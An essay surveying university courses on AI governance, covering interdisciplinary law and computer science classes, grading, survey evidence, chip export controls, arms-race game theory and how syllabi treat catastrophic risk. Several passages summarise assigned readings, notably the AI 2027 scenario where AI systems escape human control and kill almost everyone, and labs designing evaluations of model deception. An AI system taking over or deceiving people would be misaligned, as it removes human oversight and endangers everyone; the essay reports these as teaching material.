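Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Governance in Higher Education* that universities teach building, assessing and governing AI as separate subjects. Engineering students concentrate on making systems work, social science students on how those systems affect society, and law students on compliance. They call this the "BAG model", a term from earlier research, and object to it because each job depends on the others. If a legislature wanted developers to test whether their models are dangerously persuasive, a lawyer working alone might write a duty that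 nobody can measure, and an engineer working alone might produce results that no regulator can use.

The claim comes from a literature review rather than a count of courses, and data on computer science students only partly support it. Weichert and Eldardiry (2025), in *Educating a Responsible AI Workforce*, cite two reviews. One found that only a third of 250 undergraduate computer science programs required a course on computing ethics, and nearly half didn't offer one. The other covered 115 technology ethics syllabi and found law and policy in 57% of them, more than any other topic. Students who take an ethics course therefore often learn some law, but many never take one.

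Sending each group to the other's introductory courses would be easier, but Claudia Schulz pointed out in *Blue Sky Ideas in Artificial Intelligence Education* (2017) that professors don't design these courses for outsiders, and that even first-year courses often cover one topic in detail instead of surveying the field. A law student could spend a whole term writing loops and sorting lists without learning how language models are tested.

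Goetze (2026), in *Simulating Interdisciplinary Ethics in the Engineering Business through an AI Startup Game*, says that engineering and computing ethics courses attract few students from other fields. Goetze would rather have engineers practice on a team with people from law and business than expect them to master those fields too. One of Goetze's examples is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Before the launch, an executive at the company that made the shuttle's rockets told its head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The head of engineering then voted to launch. The example also suggests a danger in adopting another profession's point of view, because the engineer made a worse decision when he did so.

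### Stanford's course

Law professor Nathaniel Persily, political philosopher Rob Reich, and computer scientists Anka Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo taught *Governing Artificial Intelligence* at Stanford in fall 2025, in 20 lectures of 90 minutes each. The syllabus lists the course under law, computer science, communication and political science. The law school's catalog also lists it under international policy and global studies.

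An earlier version, in spring 2025, was much closer to an ordinary law course. It carried two units instead of three, had only one cross-listing, and based grades on attendance, participation and a research paper. Stanford Law School lists its instructors as Persily, Florence G'sell and Elizabeth Kelly, a former director of the US AI Safety Institute. The fall version added the computer scientists and a technical assignment.

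Students from outside the law school had three assignments in the fall, each worth 30% of the grade, and attendance counted for the other 10%. The first was a philosophy paper of 3,000 to 3,500 words, which had to argue what ought to happen rather than what the law is. Persily and colleagues expected this to be many students' first philosophy essay. It was due on October 17, at least a month before the two most philosophical lectures, so the course could have been better ordered.

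For the second assignment, students wrote a policy memo in groups of up to three. It was due in mid-November, after the lectures on AI law in the European Union, the United States and other parts of the world.

The last was the technical governance lab, in which students designed an evaluation for a capability such as deception or persuasion. They had to identify a risk that matters for policy, criticize the existing tests for it and propose a better one. The proposal had to cover the data, the measurements and how a regulator would use the results.

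A team that chose persuasion might have some people discuss a tax proposal with a model while a control group discusses something else with it. Everyone would then rate the proposal from 0 to 100. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest shift worth detecting)²

The standard deviation measures how much people's ratings vary. If it is 25 points, each group needs about 400 people to detect a shift of 5 points and about 1,600 to detect a shift of 2.5 points. The formula can't determine how large a shift would justify restricting a model. That is a question of policy and, in the United States, of free speech law, so a mixed team has an advantage.

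The lab report was 8 to 15 pages long, depending on group size. Students didn't have to run their evaluation, but they could earn bonus credit by trying it on a few models. Making the run optional saved time, but some flaws in an evaluation become obvious only when somebody runs it.

### Why the law students had separate grades

Stanford's law school has its own grading system, with honors and passes instead of letter grades, and a curve for upper-level classes. If law and computer science students had shared a curve, a law student's chance of honors would have depended partly on how well the computer science students did. Persily therefore graded the law students separately, on a research paper of at least 25 pages due in January. A long paper also suits the law degree's research requirement, which students can meet through this course.

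Law students still had to take part in the group memo but didn't have to do the philosophy paper or the lab, so the memo was the only assignment the whole class shared. It mattered much more to some group members than to others, because it was pass-fail for law students but counted for 30% of other students' grades. The syllabus didn't require groups to mix departments, so three computer scientists could have written a memo together.

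The bigger loss is that law students could finish the course without designing an evaluation, even though they are the students most likely to draft or interpret a legal duty to run one. A short version of the lab, graded pass-fail like the memo, would have fixed this without affecting the curve.

### How other courses mix teams and grade them

At the University of Virginia, Thomas Nachbar, a law professor, and David Evans, a computer scientist, taught a joint course in fall 2025. Students did three short projects in mixed teams, followed by a longer one on a subject of their choice. The law and computer science students had separate syllabi and grades, and some readings were required for only one group. All students also wrote short individual reflections on what they had learned from the projects.

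In *Responsible AI, Law, Ethics & Society* (2026), a spring course shared by two Israeli universities, law students from Tel Aviv University worked with data science and engineering students from the Technion. Each four-hour class centered on one task that required both law and data science, and every team handed in a half-page memo and a few slides at the end. For the final project, teams audited an AI system in a field the course hadn't covered.

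In the University of Zurich's *Artificial Intelligence: Technology and Law* (2026), students each introduce themselves to the class in up to two minutes, then choose their own groups, which must include both lawyers and computer scientists. Each group writes a paper of up to 10,000 words or builds something, such as an app, with a shorter explanation. The group then defends its work at a day-long workshop, where another group has ten minutes to comment and ask questions.

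The University of Oxford's *Law and Computer Science* (2026) is an older course with a more commercial project. In most sessions, a lawyer and a computer scientist each teach for half an hour before an hour of discussion. Students also build a digital product or service, such as the email plug-in described in the University of Oxford's *Education at the Interface*, which detects requests to erase personal data. They then pitch it as if to investors. Much of the course is about technology in legal practice, so it is only partly an AI-governance course.

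| Course | Teams | What decides the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Persily and colleagues, Stanford | Up to three students for the memo | Three assignments and attendance, or a research paper for law students |
| University of Virginia | Small mixed teams formed by the instructors | For computer science students, 60% team projects and 40% individual work |
| Tel Aviv University and the Technion | Mixed teams formed by staff and fixed all term | 91% team work and 9% individual work |
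| University of Zurich | Mixed groups of three or four formed by students | One grade for the whole group |
| University of Oxford | Groups of eight, ideally half from each subject | Two individual essays, with a separate grade for the project |

### Where shared courses run into trouble

Differences between schools' calendars often complicate these courses. Stanford's law students could skip the last two lectures because they fell in the law school's reading period. The first covered antitrust and defamation, on which the law students probably had a lot to offer their classmates, and the second covered the future of AI, including existential risk. Virginia's law school had no classes on December 5, so Evans considered holding a session for only the computer science students. Zurich's course largely avoids the problem by meeting on only four days, but groups then do most of their work without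 an instructor present.

Enrollment rules also limit which courses can be shared. Stanford University (2025) lets graduate students from other departments take many law courses with the instructor's consent, but not the required first-year J.D. courses, so a shared course there has to be an upper-level elective.

Students also arrive with very different preparation. For Stanford's lecture on fairness, Persily and colleagues assigned 218 pages, including two computer science papers on mathematical definitions of fairness and a 92-page law review article. Most students would have found at least one of these difficult. Virginia's prerequisites for computer science students reduce the gap on one side only. At Oxford, computer science students get two and a half hours of classes on essay writing and can hand in a practice essay. This takes few resources, and other schools could easily copy it.

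Teams often have a strong incentive to split the work by discipline, because a project is finished fastest when the law student writes the legal part and the computer scientist builds the rest. Each student then practices what they already know. Oxford's exam is a good remedy because students from both subjects answer the same essay questions on their own. Instructors elsewhere could ask the law student to present the technical part of a project and the computer scientist to present the legal part.

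Group grades make it easier for students to do nothing. At Tel Aviv University and the Technion, a student whose team averaged 90% would finish with about 82% after scoring zero on all individual work. At Virginia, a computer science student in the same position would finish with about 54% under the standard weights. But a course with too little teamwork gives students no reason to learn to work together, so Virginia's split seems a reasonable compromise.

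The main drawback of a shared course is the faculty time it takes. If a university gives two professors full teaching credit for it, the university loses another course that one of them could have taught. If each professor gets half credit, both may still have to attend every class. Stanford's course had four instructors and three assistants. Weuts and colleagues also name institutional inertia, too little faculty training and too few resources as barriers. Henderson, who is qualified in both law and computer science, can teach the Princeton course without a second professor.

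Small classes make the cost per student higher still. Oxford admits at most 20 students from each discipline because its project doesn't work well with more than five groups. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes two Harvard courses that combined computer science with ethics, each taking 24 to 36 students when 140 to 150 applied, or about a quarter at most.

### Surveys before and after AI policy lectures

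The best-documented results come from a smaller change, adding a few policy lectures to an existing computer science course. In fall 2024, Weichert and Eldardiry ended a graduate machine learning course with a lecture on ethics and then one on regulation. They surveyed 17 students before the lectures and 13 after.

| Share of students who agreed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Could discuss AI regulation with peers | 41% | 62% |
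| Felt confident about applying AI policies at work | 59% | 69% |
| Interested in AI policy as a career | 18% | 38% |

The increase in career interest was only from 3 of 17 students to 5 of 13. If the lectures had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 24% of the time. The surveys were anonymous, so Weichert and Eldardiry couldn't match each student's answers before and after. Attendance was 25% to 50% lower than usual, partly because the lectures came after the final exam, and the students who came were probably more interested in policy than those who didn't.

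Students' ethical attitudes hardly changed. Weichert and Eldardiry think this is because students form these attitudes mainly through their own use of AI, but lectures that were not very persuasive would also explain the result.

In *The AI Policy Module*, Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) then tested a three-lecture version in a graduate course on computing ethics. Forty-four students answered the first survey and 30 the second, rating 14 statements on a five-point scale. Six averages changed significantly. The largest increase was in students' plans to follow news about regulation, from 3.11 to 3.67. Students also agreed more strongly that governments and companies should do more to protect users and society, but they became slightly more likely to think that the government already regulated AI adequately. Career interest did not change significantly.

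The analysis makes these changes look more certain than they are. Weichert and colleagues compared the later answers with the average from the first survey as if that average were exact, although it came from only 44 people. After a rough correction, which assumes that answers varied equally in both surveys, only two of the six changes remain statistically significant, those about protecting users and protecting society. Both are changes in opinion, so they don't show that students understood regulation any better.

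Neither experiment included law or policy students, so the results provide little evidence about mixed classes. The evidence on those is mostly instructors' impressions. In the University of Oxford's *Creating ‘bilingual’ thinkers*, Rebecca Williams looks back on six years of the shared course and reports that many students feel they understand their own discipline better after seeing it from the perspective of others. That is plausible, but the students chose the course and might have learned as much in a good ordinary one. A fairer test would assign volunteers at random to mixed or single-discipline teams, give every team the same AI bill to improve, and have experts score the results without knowing which teams were mixed.

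## AI in international relations and security studies courses

Courses in international relations and security studies have to deal with the fact that no world authority can make governments keep their promises, a problem most law and policy courses can set aside. Students therefore spend more time on power and trust than on statutes. The courses usually cover military uses of AI, US-China competition, chips and export controls, and international institutions.

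### What the courses cover

Arora's *Markets, Models and Militaries* (2026), an elective at the Jindal School of International Affairs in India, touches on all of these. It has no prerequisites and is open to bachelor's and master's students. Four of the 13 teaching weeks are on AI, and most of the rest cover other technologies, such as satellites, brain implants and nuclear weapons. Krause (2026) takes a similar approach at Georgia Tech, where students learn to assess any technology's importance for international affairs. This breadth makes it easy to compare technologies, but Arora's course has only one week for AI governance, ethics and global cooperation together.

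In the week on militaries, Arora's students read Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage they expect. Both rules require judgment about a particular situation, so a class has to ask whether software can make that judgment and who is responsible for its mistakes. The optional readings include a magazine investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets in Gaza, and accounts by Israeli officers who favor such technology. The magazine reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds approving a target. The Israeli military disputed its account, but students can still ask whether human approval is a meaningful check if it takes seconds. Five of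 the week's six required readings are by Americans or the US government, which is a narrow selection for an Indian course.

Military colleges tend to emphasize using AI. The Naval War College's electives for 2026–27 include two new ones, *Large Language Models for Warfighters* and *Writing with AI*. The US Army's staff college has a new elective on how AI works and how to use it skillfully, according to *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (2026). The Marine Corps War College is trying out AI in planning and wargames, according to *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* (2025). Officers need these skills, and a commander who knows how models fail is less likely to trust one blindly. But an officer could learn all of this without considering when a machine should be allowed to choose a target. The Naval War College does have a program on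 ethics and emerging military technology, but students must interview for a place.

Some civilian courses also teach both the uses of AI and its governance. Columbia University's *AI & Conflict Prevention* (2026), a seminar for up to 25 students, covers how AI could help peacekeepers anticipate conflicts and how the United Nations should guide its use.

Alex Iftimie, OpenAI's deputy general counsel and a former national security official at the Justice Department, teaches *AI & National Security*, a Stanford Law School seminar on competition between the United States and China. Few academics can know as much as he does about how a developer prepares for catastrophic risk. But OpenAI competes with Chinese developers and needs a lot of chips and power, so it has an interest in how future officials see competition with China. The guest speakers from government and civil society should help balance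 his perspective.

Henry Farrell spent a week of a fall 2024 course at Johns Hopkins on whether there is an AI arms race, according to Programmable Mutter's *A syllabus for the new global politics*. In an arms race, each state builds more because the other does. Much American spending on AI would probably continue even if China stopped, because American companies are also competing with each other for customers. A treaty would have to address that competition too. Middlebury's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* focuses on the balance between governments and technology companies.

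Classes on international institutions usually cover more countries. Arora assigns material on the UN's scientific panel on AI and recommends the African Union's AI strategy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Teaching in the AI Era*, the technology policy specialist Kat Duffy pointed out that rich countries with AI developers focus on reducing risks, while the African Union cares more about fair access. A student who has read only about the United States and China could easily design a treaty that most other countries have no reason to sign.

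### Why governments control chips

The most advanced AI chips depend on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them in California. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Nearly all the fast memory these chips use comes from three companies in South Korea and the United States.

In what Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence," a state that controls a hub in a global network can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Farrell and Arora both assign Farrell and Newman's article in the first week.

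Ideas have no such hub, and anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them, whereas a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and restricted exports of some models' parameters. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and withdrew most of it in November 2026, including the category for parameters, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

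### What an export control does, step by step

An export control requires a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles licenses for chips. Its latest change, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. A seller now must work through five questions.

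1. Is the chip powerful enough to need a license? The main measure, total processing performance, is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800.
2. Does American law apply? It covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so production in Taiwan is no escape.
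3. Where is the chip going? China and many other countries require a license. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there if the seller reports the sale.
4. Who will own or use it? In May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded sellers that a company with its headquarters in China needs a license even for a data center elsewhere. The November rule also covers data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies.
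5. Will officials grant the license? They may start from a presumption of denial or judge each application on its merits.

Suppose a data center in Norway buys 1,000 H200s to rent to a Chinese company. Norway isn't a restricted destination, but the seller needs a license if it knows about the plan, because the chips have a combined score of 15.8 million and the rule's limit for remote access is 12 million. With 700 chips, the score would be 11.1 million, under the limit. Splitting 1,000 chips between two linked data centers wouldn't help, because the rule counts them together. An exception would apply if the Chinese company only wanted to use the chips to recommend products to online shoppers.

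The limit equals about 760 H200 chips. Even at full speed, they would take about five months to reach the European Union's compute threshold of 10^25 operations, so the rule applies to customers well below frontier scale. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so a class could submit a comment of its own.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export H200s from the United States to China. The seller must show that American customers won't have to wait longer, and can ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as to American customers. An independent American lab must test samples from each shipment. Oddly, the presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese companies' data centers outside China, so a Chinese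 company could have a better chance of getting the chips in Shanghai than in Singapore. The November rule's official summary mentions no change to this policy. Students could try to defend treating the two locations differently.

Other schools teach these rules in broader courses. *Intersection of International Business and National Security*, at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, covers them alongside older controls on weapons of mass destruction. In Harvard Law School's *Economic Security, Technology and Global Governance* (2025), students apply the tools of policymakers and company lawyers to a complex real-world problem.

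### Whether chip controls work

The American government's case for restricting chip exports is that training advanced models takes many advanced chips, so a country that can't get them will fall behind. The November rule closes a gap in these restrictions, since a Chinese company that couldn't buy chips could still rent them abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Students who plan to work on such rules should know that the agency that issues a rule may not have made the policy.

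Critics argue that export controls backfire by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, and that Washington loses its leverage if those companies catch up. American sellers also lose revenue that could pay for research. Allies may resent the rules too. Morrison Foerster notes that both U.S. partner countries and industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule.

Critics and supporters of US chip restrictions both use DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek trained the model on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had modified to comply with the 2022 rules. Critics see it as proof that the restrictions led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. Supporters reply that the US didn't ban the H800 until late 2023, so the model is weak evidence about the tighter rules that followed. They also point out that DeepSeek's founder called chip restrictions the company's main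 problem.

Export controls could well slow China's progress in AI now and make it more self-sufficient later. If so, the disagreement is mostly about how long the delay lasts and what the United States does with that time. Nobody can observe how China would have developed without controls, so confident estimates of their effect are suspect. Open Casebook's *AI and Law* asks students to compare export controls with market incentives, which is useful because a policy can work and still be worse than the alternative.

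### A race between two countries

International relations courses often explain arms races with the security dilemma. When a state arms itself for defense, its neighbors can't be sure of its intentions, so they arm too, and everyone may end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition, since a model that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them. Arora assigns a 1984 article in which Jack Levy argued that scholars had defined the offense-defense balance too vaguely for it to be very useful.

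Suppose two countries each decide whether to test new models thoroughly or skip the tests and race. If both test, each gets benefits worth 10. A country that races alone takes 6 of the other's benefits. Each racer also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 30, so each racer lowers both countries' expected payoffs by 3. In the payoff table, Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

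| | B tests | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 1, 13 |
| A races | 13, 1 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A gains 3 by racing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 4 instead of 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the argument depends on. If the disaster meant a loss of 70, a country that raced would lose 7 to gain 6, so it should test even if its rival races. "If we don't, they will" is therefore a good reason to race only if the disaster is unlikely or mild enough. Two officials who agree about everything else could disagree about racing because they estimate this risk differently.

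Another change makes the game more like the security dilemma. Suppose a lone racer gains only 2, while its rival still loses 6. Country A now prefers to test if B tests (10 against 9) and to race if B races (4 against 1). It should race if it thinks the chance of B racing is above 25%. Two countries that both prefer to test together could end up racing because each misjudged the other.

### What verification and repeated play change

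In this last version, reliable information about the other country is enough to prevent a race. In the original table, preventing a race also requires a penalty for racing. Suppose inspectors catch racers half the time and the penalty is 8, which averages to 4. If the other country tests, racing is now worth 9, less than the 10 from testing. If the other country races, racing is worth 0, less than the 1 from testing. Both countries therefore test. In general, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must be more than 3.

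Repeated play can replace the penalty. Suppose the countries face the same choice every year, and each tests until the other races, then races forever. A cheater gains 3 once and loses 6 in every later year. If δ is the weight that a country gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, cheating doesn't pay when

3 ≤ 6δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3

If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* years, the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1/3. With a four-year delay, δ must be at least 0.76. Faster detection lowers this threshold, so less patient governments can cooperate. But this all assumes that later years still matter. If one country could turn an early lead into permanent dominance, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it.

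Arora also assigns *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter rivals from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to it. This needs no treaty, but a government would have to find the project and judge its progress correctly, and an attack on a data center could start a war.

Persily and colleagues cover proposals for international oversight of training compute and assign a RAND report on building checks into AI chips. Inspectors could also count chips or measure a data center's electricity use. They wouldn't have to examine every chip, because if 1% of a center's chips were doing secret training, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. It is harder to tell what a chip has been doing without exposing trade secrets, and to find undeclared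 data centers.

### How far the historical analogies go

Nuclear arms control is the best evidence that rivals who distrust each other can limit a dangerous technology. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Large data centers are also hard to hide, but the chips inside them, unlike missile launchers, can switch from running a hospital's software to training a military model. Private companies also own most frontier models, whereas governments owned the missiles. Even nuclear arms control was fragile, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

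Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors keep accounts of the material and treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb. AI chips are also scarce and countable, and have both peaceful and military uses. Many states accepted nuclear inspections partly in return for help with nuclear power, and access to chips could be offered in a similar bargain.

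The comparison between an AI agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fails in two ways. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, but an AI agency would have to keep lowering its compute threshold as algorithms improved. A state could also steal a model's parameters and skip the training run that inspectors were looking for. The IAEA's record is mixed too. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret program before 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA can report violations, but punishment is mostly up to the UN Security Council, where five nuclear powers have vetoes. Cheating in the payoff table therefore carries no dependable penalty, even when inspectors detect it.

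Aviation regulation is a better model for dealing with AI accidents than with AI races. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum standards, and a country can refuse airlines from places that fall short, so governments have a strong reason to comply. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, so manufacturers elsewhere can fix the same fault. This works because each crash is limited and leaves people able to learn from it, which may not be true of an AI catastrophe. Engineers also know far more about the loads on a wing than evaluators know about the situations a model will face. Even with that knowledge, aviation regulators can fail. The American regulator left much of the safety checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing, and two crashes killed 346 people.

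Persily and colleagues assign a RAND report on historical analogies in their second lecture, which covers nuclear power, biotechnology and the internet. Students would probably learn more from identifying the feature that made an old rule work, and then checking whether AI has it, than from debating which technology AI resembles most. Baele, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *AI IR*, similarly urge scholars to assess AI's effects in specific areas and to critically examine grand claims of a revolution in world politics.

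### Preparing people to teach the subject

Early instructors had little to build on. In 2018 Remco Zwetsloot compiled a syllabus, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, for what is now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization then part of the University of Oxford. It was meant for AI specialists interested in international relations, international relations specialists who wanted to work on AI, and newcomers to both fields. It was far too long for a normal course, so instructors had to cut it.

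The syllabus is now mainly of historical interest. When Zwetsloot compiled it, the United States hadn't begun its broad controls on AI chips, few people had used a large language model, and the UN had no scientific panel on AI. Today's courses cover all three topics. The older questions about races and cooperation have dated less. Persily and colleagues' optional readings still include an article against zero-sum thinking that Zwetsloot wrote with Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding in the same year as the syllabus.

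Keeping a syllabus current is still hard. In October 2025, Persily and colleagues' required readings included a guide to the AI Diffusion Rule, although the Commerce Department had announced five months earlier that it would not enforce the rule. That announcement was only in the optional readings. Instructors can find newer material in Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and National Security* (2026), a supplement updated in August, but it predates the November chip rule.

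Faculty can also take courses themselves. Edson (2025), in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, invited a political science mailing list to join a free online course from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. The course ran from November to February and took about five hours a week, roughly 65 hours in all. It follows a textbook by Hendrycks, the center's director, who co-wrote the sabotage proposal, so professors will probably find the best criticisms of that proposal elsewhere. The center doesn't appear to have published figures on how many participants later taught the subject.

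## Catastrophic risk and present-day harms in the syllabus

The Center for AI Safety's free course focuses on catastrophic risk throughout. For-credit courses in law and policy schools seem to spend far more time on present-day harms. Instructors who cover catastrophic risk disagree about where in the course it belongs.

### Counting sessions and readings

In the counts below, a session is about catastrophic risk if its title or description mentions harm on that scale, such as human extinction or biological weapons. It is about present-day harms if its title or description mentions discrimination, privacy loss, disinformation, defamation, physical or psychological injury, or job losses. Sessions that only survey a country's laws, or cover only copyright or competition, count as neither. Required readings are classified by their main subject, except that statutes and lawsuits are classified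 by the harm they address.

The table gives full counts for three courses. For seven others, it shows only whether a description or outline names each kind of harm. The seven are the "AI Triad" course at Harvard Law School, DPI-685 at Harvard Kennedy School, Salib's seminar at Houston, a six-meeting seminar at Columbia Law School, the new governance course at Santa Clara Law, the joint course of Tel Aviv University and the Technion, and Duke Law's *Advanced Topics in AI Law and Policy*, which in spring 2026 was about AI's effects on mental privacy and psychological wellbeing.

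| Course | Catastrophic risk only | Present-day harms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persily and colleagues, Stanford, 2025 (20 sessions, 128 readings) | 2 sessions, 6 readings | 6 sessions, 22 readings | 0 sessions, 1 reading |
| Ferraro and Jaffer, George Mason, 2026 (13 sessions, 53 readings) | 0 sessions, 4 readings | 3 sessions, 23 readings | 1 session, 0 readings |
| Henderson, Princeton, 2024 (12 sessions, 43 readings) | 0 sessions, 0 readings | 4 sessions, 18 readings | 0 sessions, 2 readings |
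| Harvard Law, AI Triad | | | Named |
| Harvard Kennedy School, DPI-685 | | | Named |
| Salib, Houston | | | Named (six classes on catastrophe) |
| Columbia | | Named | |
| Santa Clara | | Named | |
| Tel Aviv and the Technion | | Named | |
| Duke | | Named | |

In the three full syllabi, 13 of 45 sessions are about present-day harms alone, two are about catastrophic risk alone, and one covers both. The readings show a similar gap, with 63 on present-day harms and 10 on catastrophic risk. Ferraro and Jaffer give page numbers for every class except the last. Of the 500 pages in those classes, about 212 are on present-day harms and 34 on catastrophic risk. Henderson's only reading about a catastrophic attack, a RAND study of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks, is optional.

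The sample is small and not random, and it probably overstates how often courses cover catastrophic risk, because three of the ten were included partly for their interest in frontier models. The count also depends on how sessions are classified. The number touching on catastrophic risk would rise from three to seven if it included Stanford's lectures on American law and national security, George Mason's class on SB 53 and Princeton's class on national security.

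Titles are no shortcut, since "risk management" in the name of Florida State University College of Law's course means managing a company's legal exposure.

Published syllabus studies don't establish how courses divide their time between catastrophic risk and present-day harms. Weichert and Eldardiry cite a review of 115 technology ethics syllabi that counted how many covered a topic such as law, but that count doesn't show how much time the topic got. Johnson and Shen sorted law school courses by subject, but not by kind of harm.

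Law professors teach mainly from cases, and there are many about discrimination and defamation but none about an AI catastrophe. The availability of cases explains George Mason's syllabus better than any view about which harms matter most, so the imbalance isn't proof of neglect.

### Three ways to arrange a course

For the first lecture, Persily and colleagues assign readings that disagree about AI's future. *AI 2027*, a 71-page scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon outgrow human control. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone. Students also read *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and that societies will have time to adapt. A shorter piece by Helen Toner covers the unresolved debates.

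This is a lively way to begin, but students have to judge the two forecasts a week before they learn how a model works. The course returns to existential risk only in the last lecture, ten weeks later. That lecture has 16 required readings, including a short story by Ursula Le Guin and two papers on whose opinions language models reflect. Only two are mainly about catastrophe: a review of the evidence for existential risk and the proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage. Law students can skip this lecture for their reading period, so they can finish the course having discussed catastrophic risk as a topic in its own right only on the first day. Moving the lecture to early November would solve this.

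The "AI Triad" course at Harvard Law School (full title *Debates on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*) spends the whole semester on the disagreement. The instructors describe three communities. Accelerationists believe that AI will dramatically improve human life. Safetyists worry about catastrophic or existential risks. Skeptics doubt that AI will transform society and would rather focus on existing problems, such as biased systems. Students hear from guests who hold each view, read the relevant legal texts, and work out what each view assumes. They then propose their own interventions, which can be laws, technical standards, new institutions or engineering.

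The course avoids Stanford's problem with the order of topics by starting with an intensive technical introduction. It is also selective. To enroll for spring 2026, students had to apply by the end of October, and the instructors preferred those who had already taken a course on technology. The course is meant for students planning to work in the technology industry, technology law, or a related nonprofit or government body, so it reaches few of the generalists who will deal with AI only occasionally.

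Giving three camps equal treatment is also hard in practice. The course's page at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists a speaker series with five events, including Gabriel Weil's talk on tort law and catastrophic risk and another event on lawsuits for safe AI. None of the five titles mentions a present-day harm, although the guests may well have discussed some.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor now at the University of Texas, wrote *A template syllabus* to train "AI emergency planners". The 16-week course requires no prior knowledge of AI. Students first study the potentially catastrophic consequences of developing AI without adequate rules, then specific risks, then the tools for reducing them. The syllabus is published on Open Casebook and is free for anyone to copy and change.

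Most of the grade depends on proposals to reduce risk. The main project, worth 60%, has three parts:

- a review of at least ten or so sources from several disciplines (15%)
- a memo to a specific official who could carry out the student's proposal (30%)
- a ten-minute pitch, which classmates score for clarity, persuasiveness, research and legal basis (15%)

Another 25% of the grade comes from the student's two best "threat exercises", each two to four pages long. The student picks a threat, identifies what makes it more or less likely, and lists who could change those factors and what they could do. The student then finds the legal basis for each action and the barriers to it. This is a good exercise for lawyers because it turns a vague fear into a question about someone's legal powers. For example, a student worried about AI-designed pathogens might ask whether any agency can require companies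 that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers.

The template is less extreme than its opening suggests. Students can choose a short-term risk for the project, and the second part covers speech, administrative, international, liability and contract law much as an ordinary survey course would. The template is also unfinished and out of date. Four of the five classes in the second part have no exercise yet, and the recommended readings on liability include a proposed directive that the European Commission has since withdrawn.

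### The case for starting with catastrophe

Students can learn about discrimination, privacy and defamation in other courses, but if the AI course leaves out catastrophic risk, they may never study it. Lawsuits are little use after a catastrophe, so people who know how to write the rules have to write them beforehand.

Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024), in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, argue that lawyers are well suited to this work. They see the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users want, as a version of the principal-agent problem. A client who hires an agent can't watch everything the agent does or write a contract that covers every situation, and much of contract and corporate law deals with the resulting problems. The analogy has limits, since the threat of lawsuits and prison may not deter a model as it does a human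 agent, but it lets law students approach the subject without mathematics.

*Big bang, low bar* answers critics who call the risk speculative with a basic principle of risk management, that the worse a possible failure would be, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A nuclear reactor, for example, should have a containment building even if it probably won't melt down. The paper quotes two such critics, a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger purely hypothetical.

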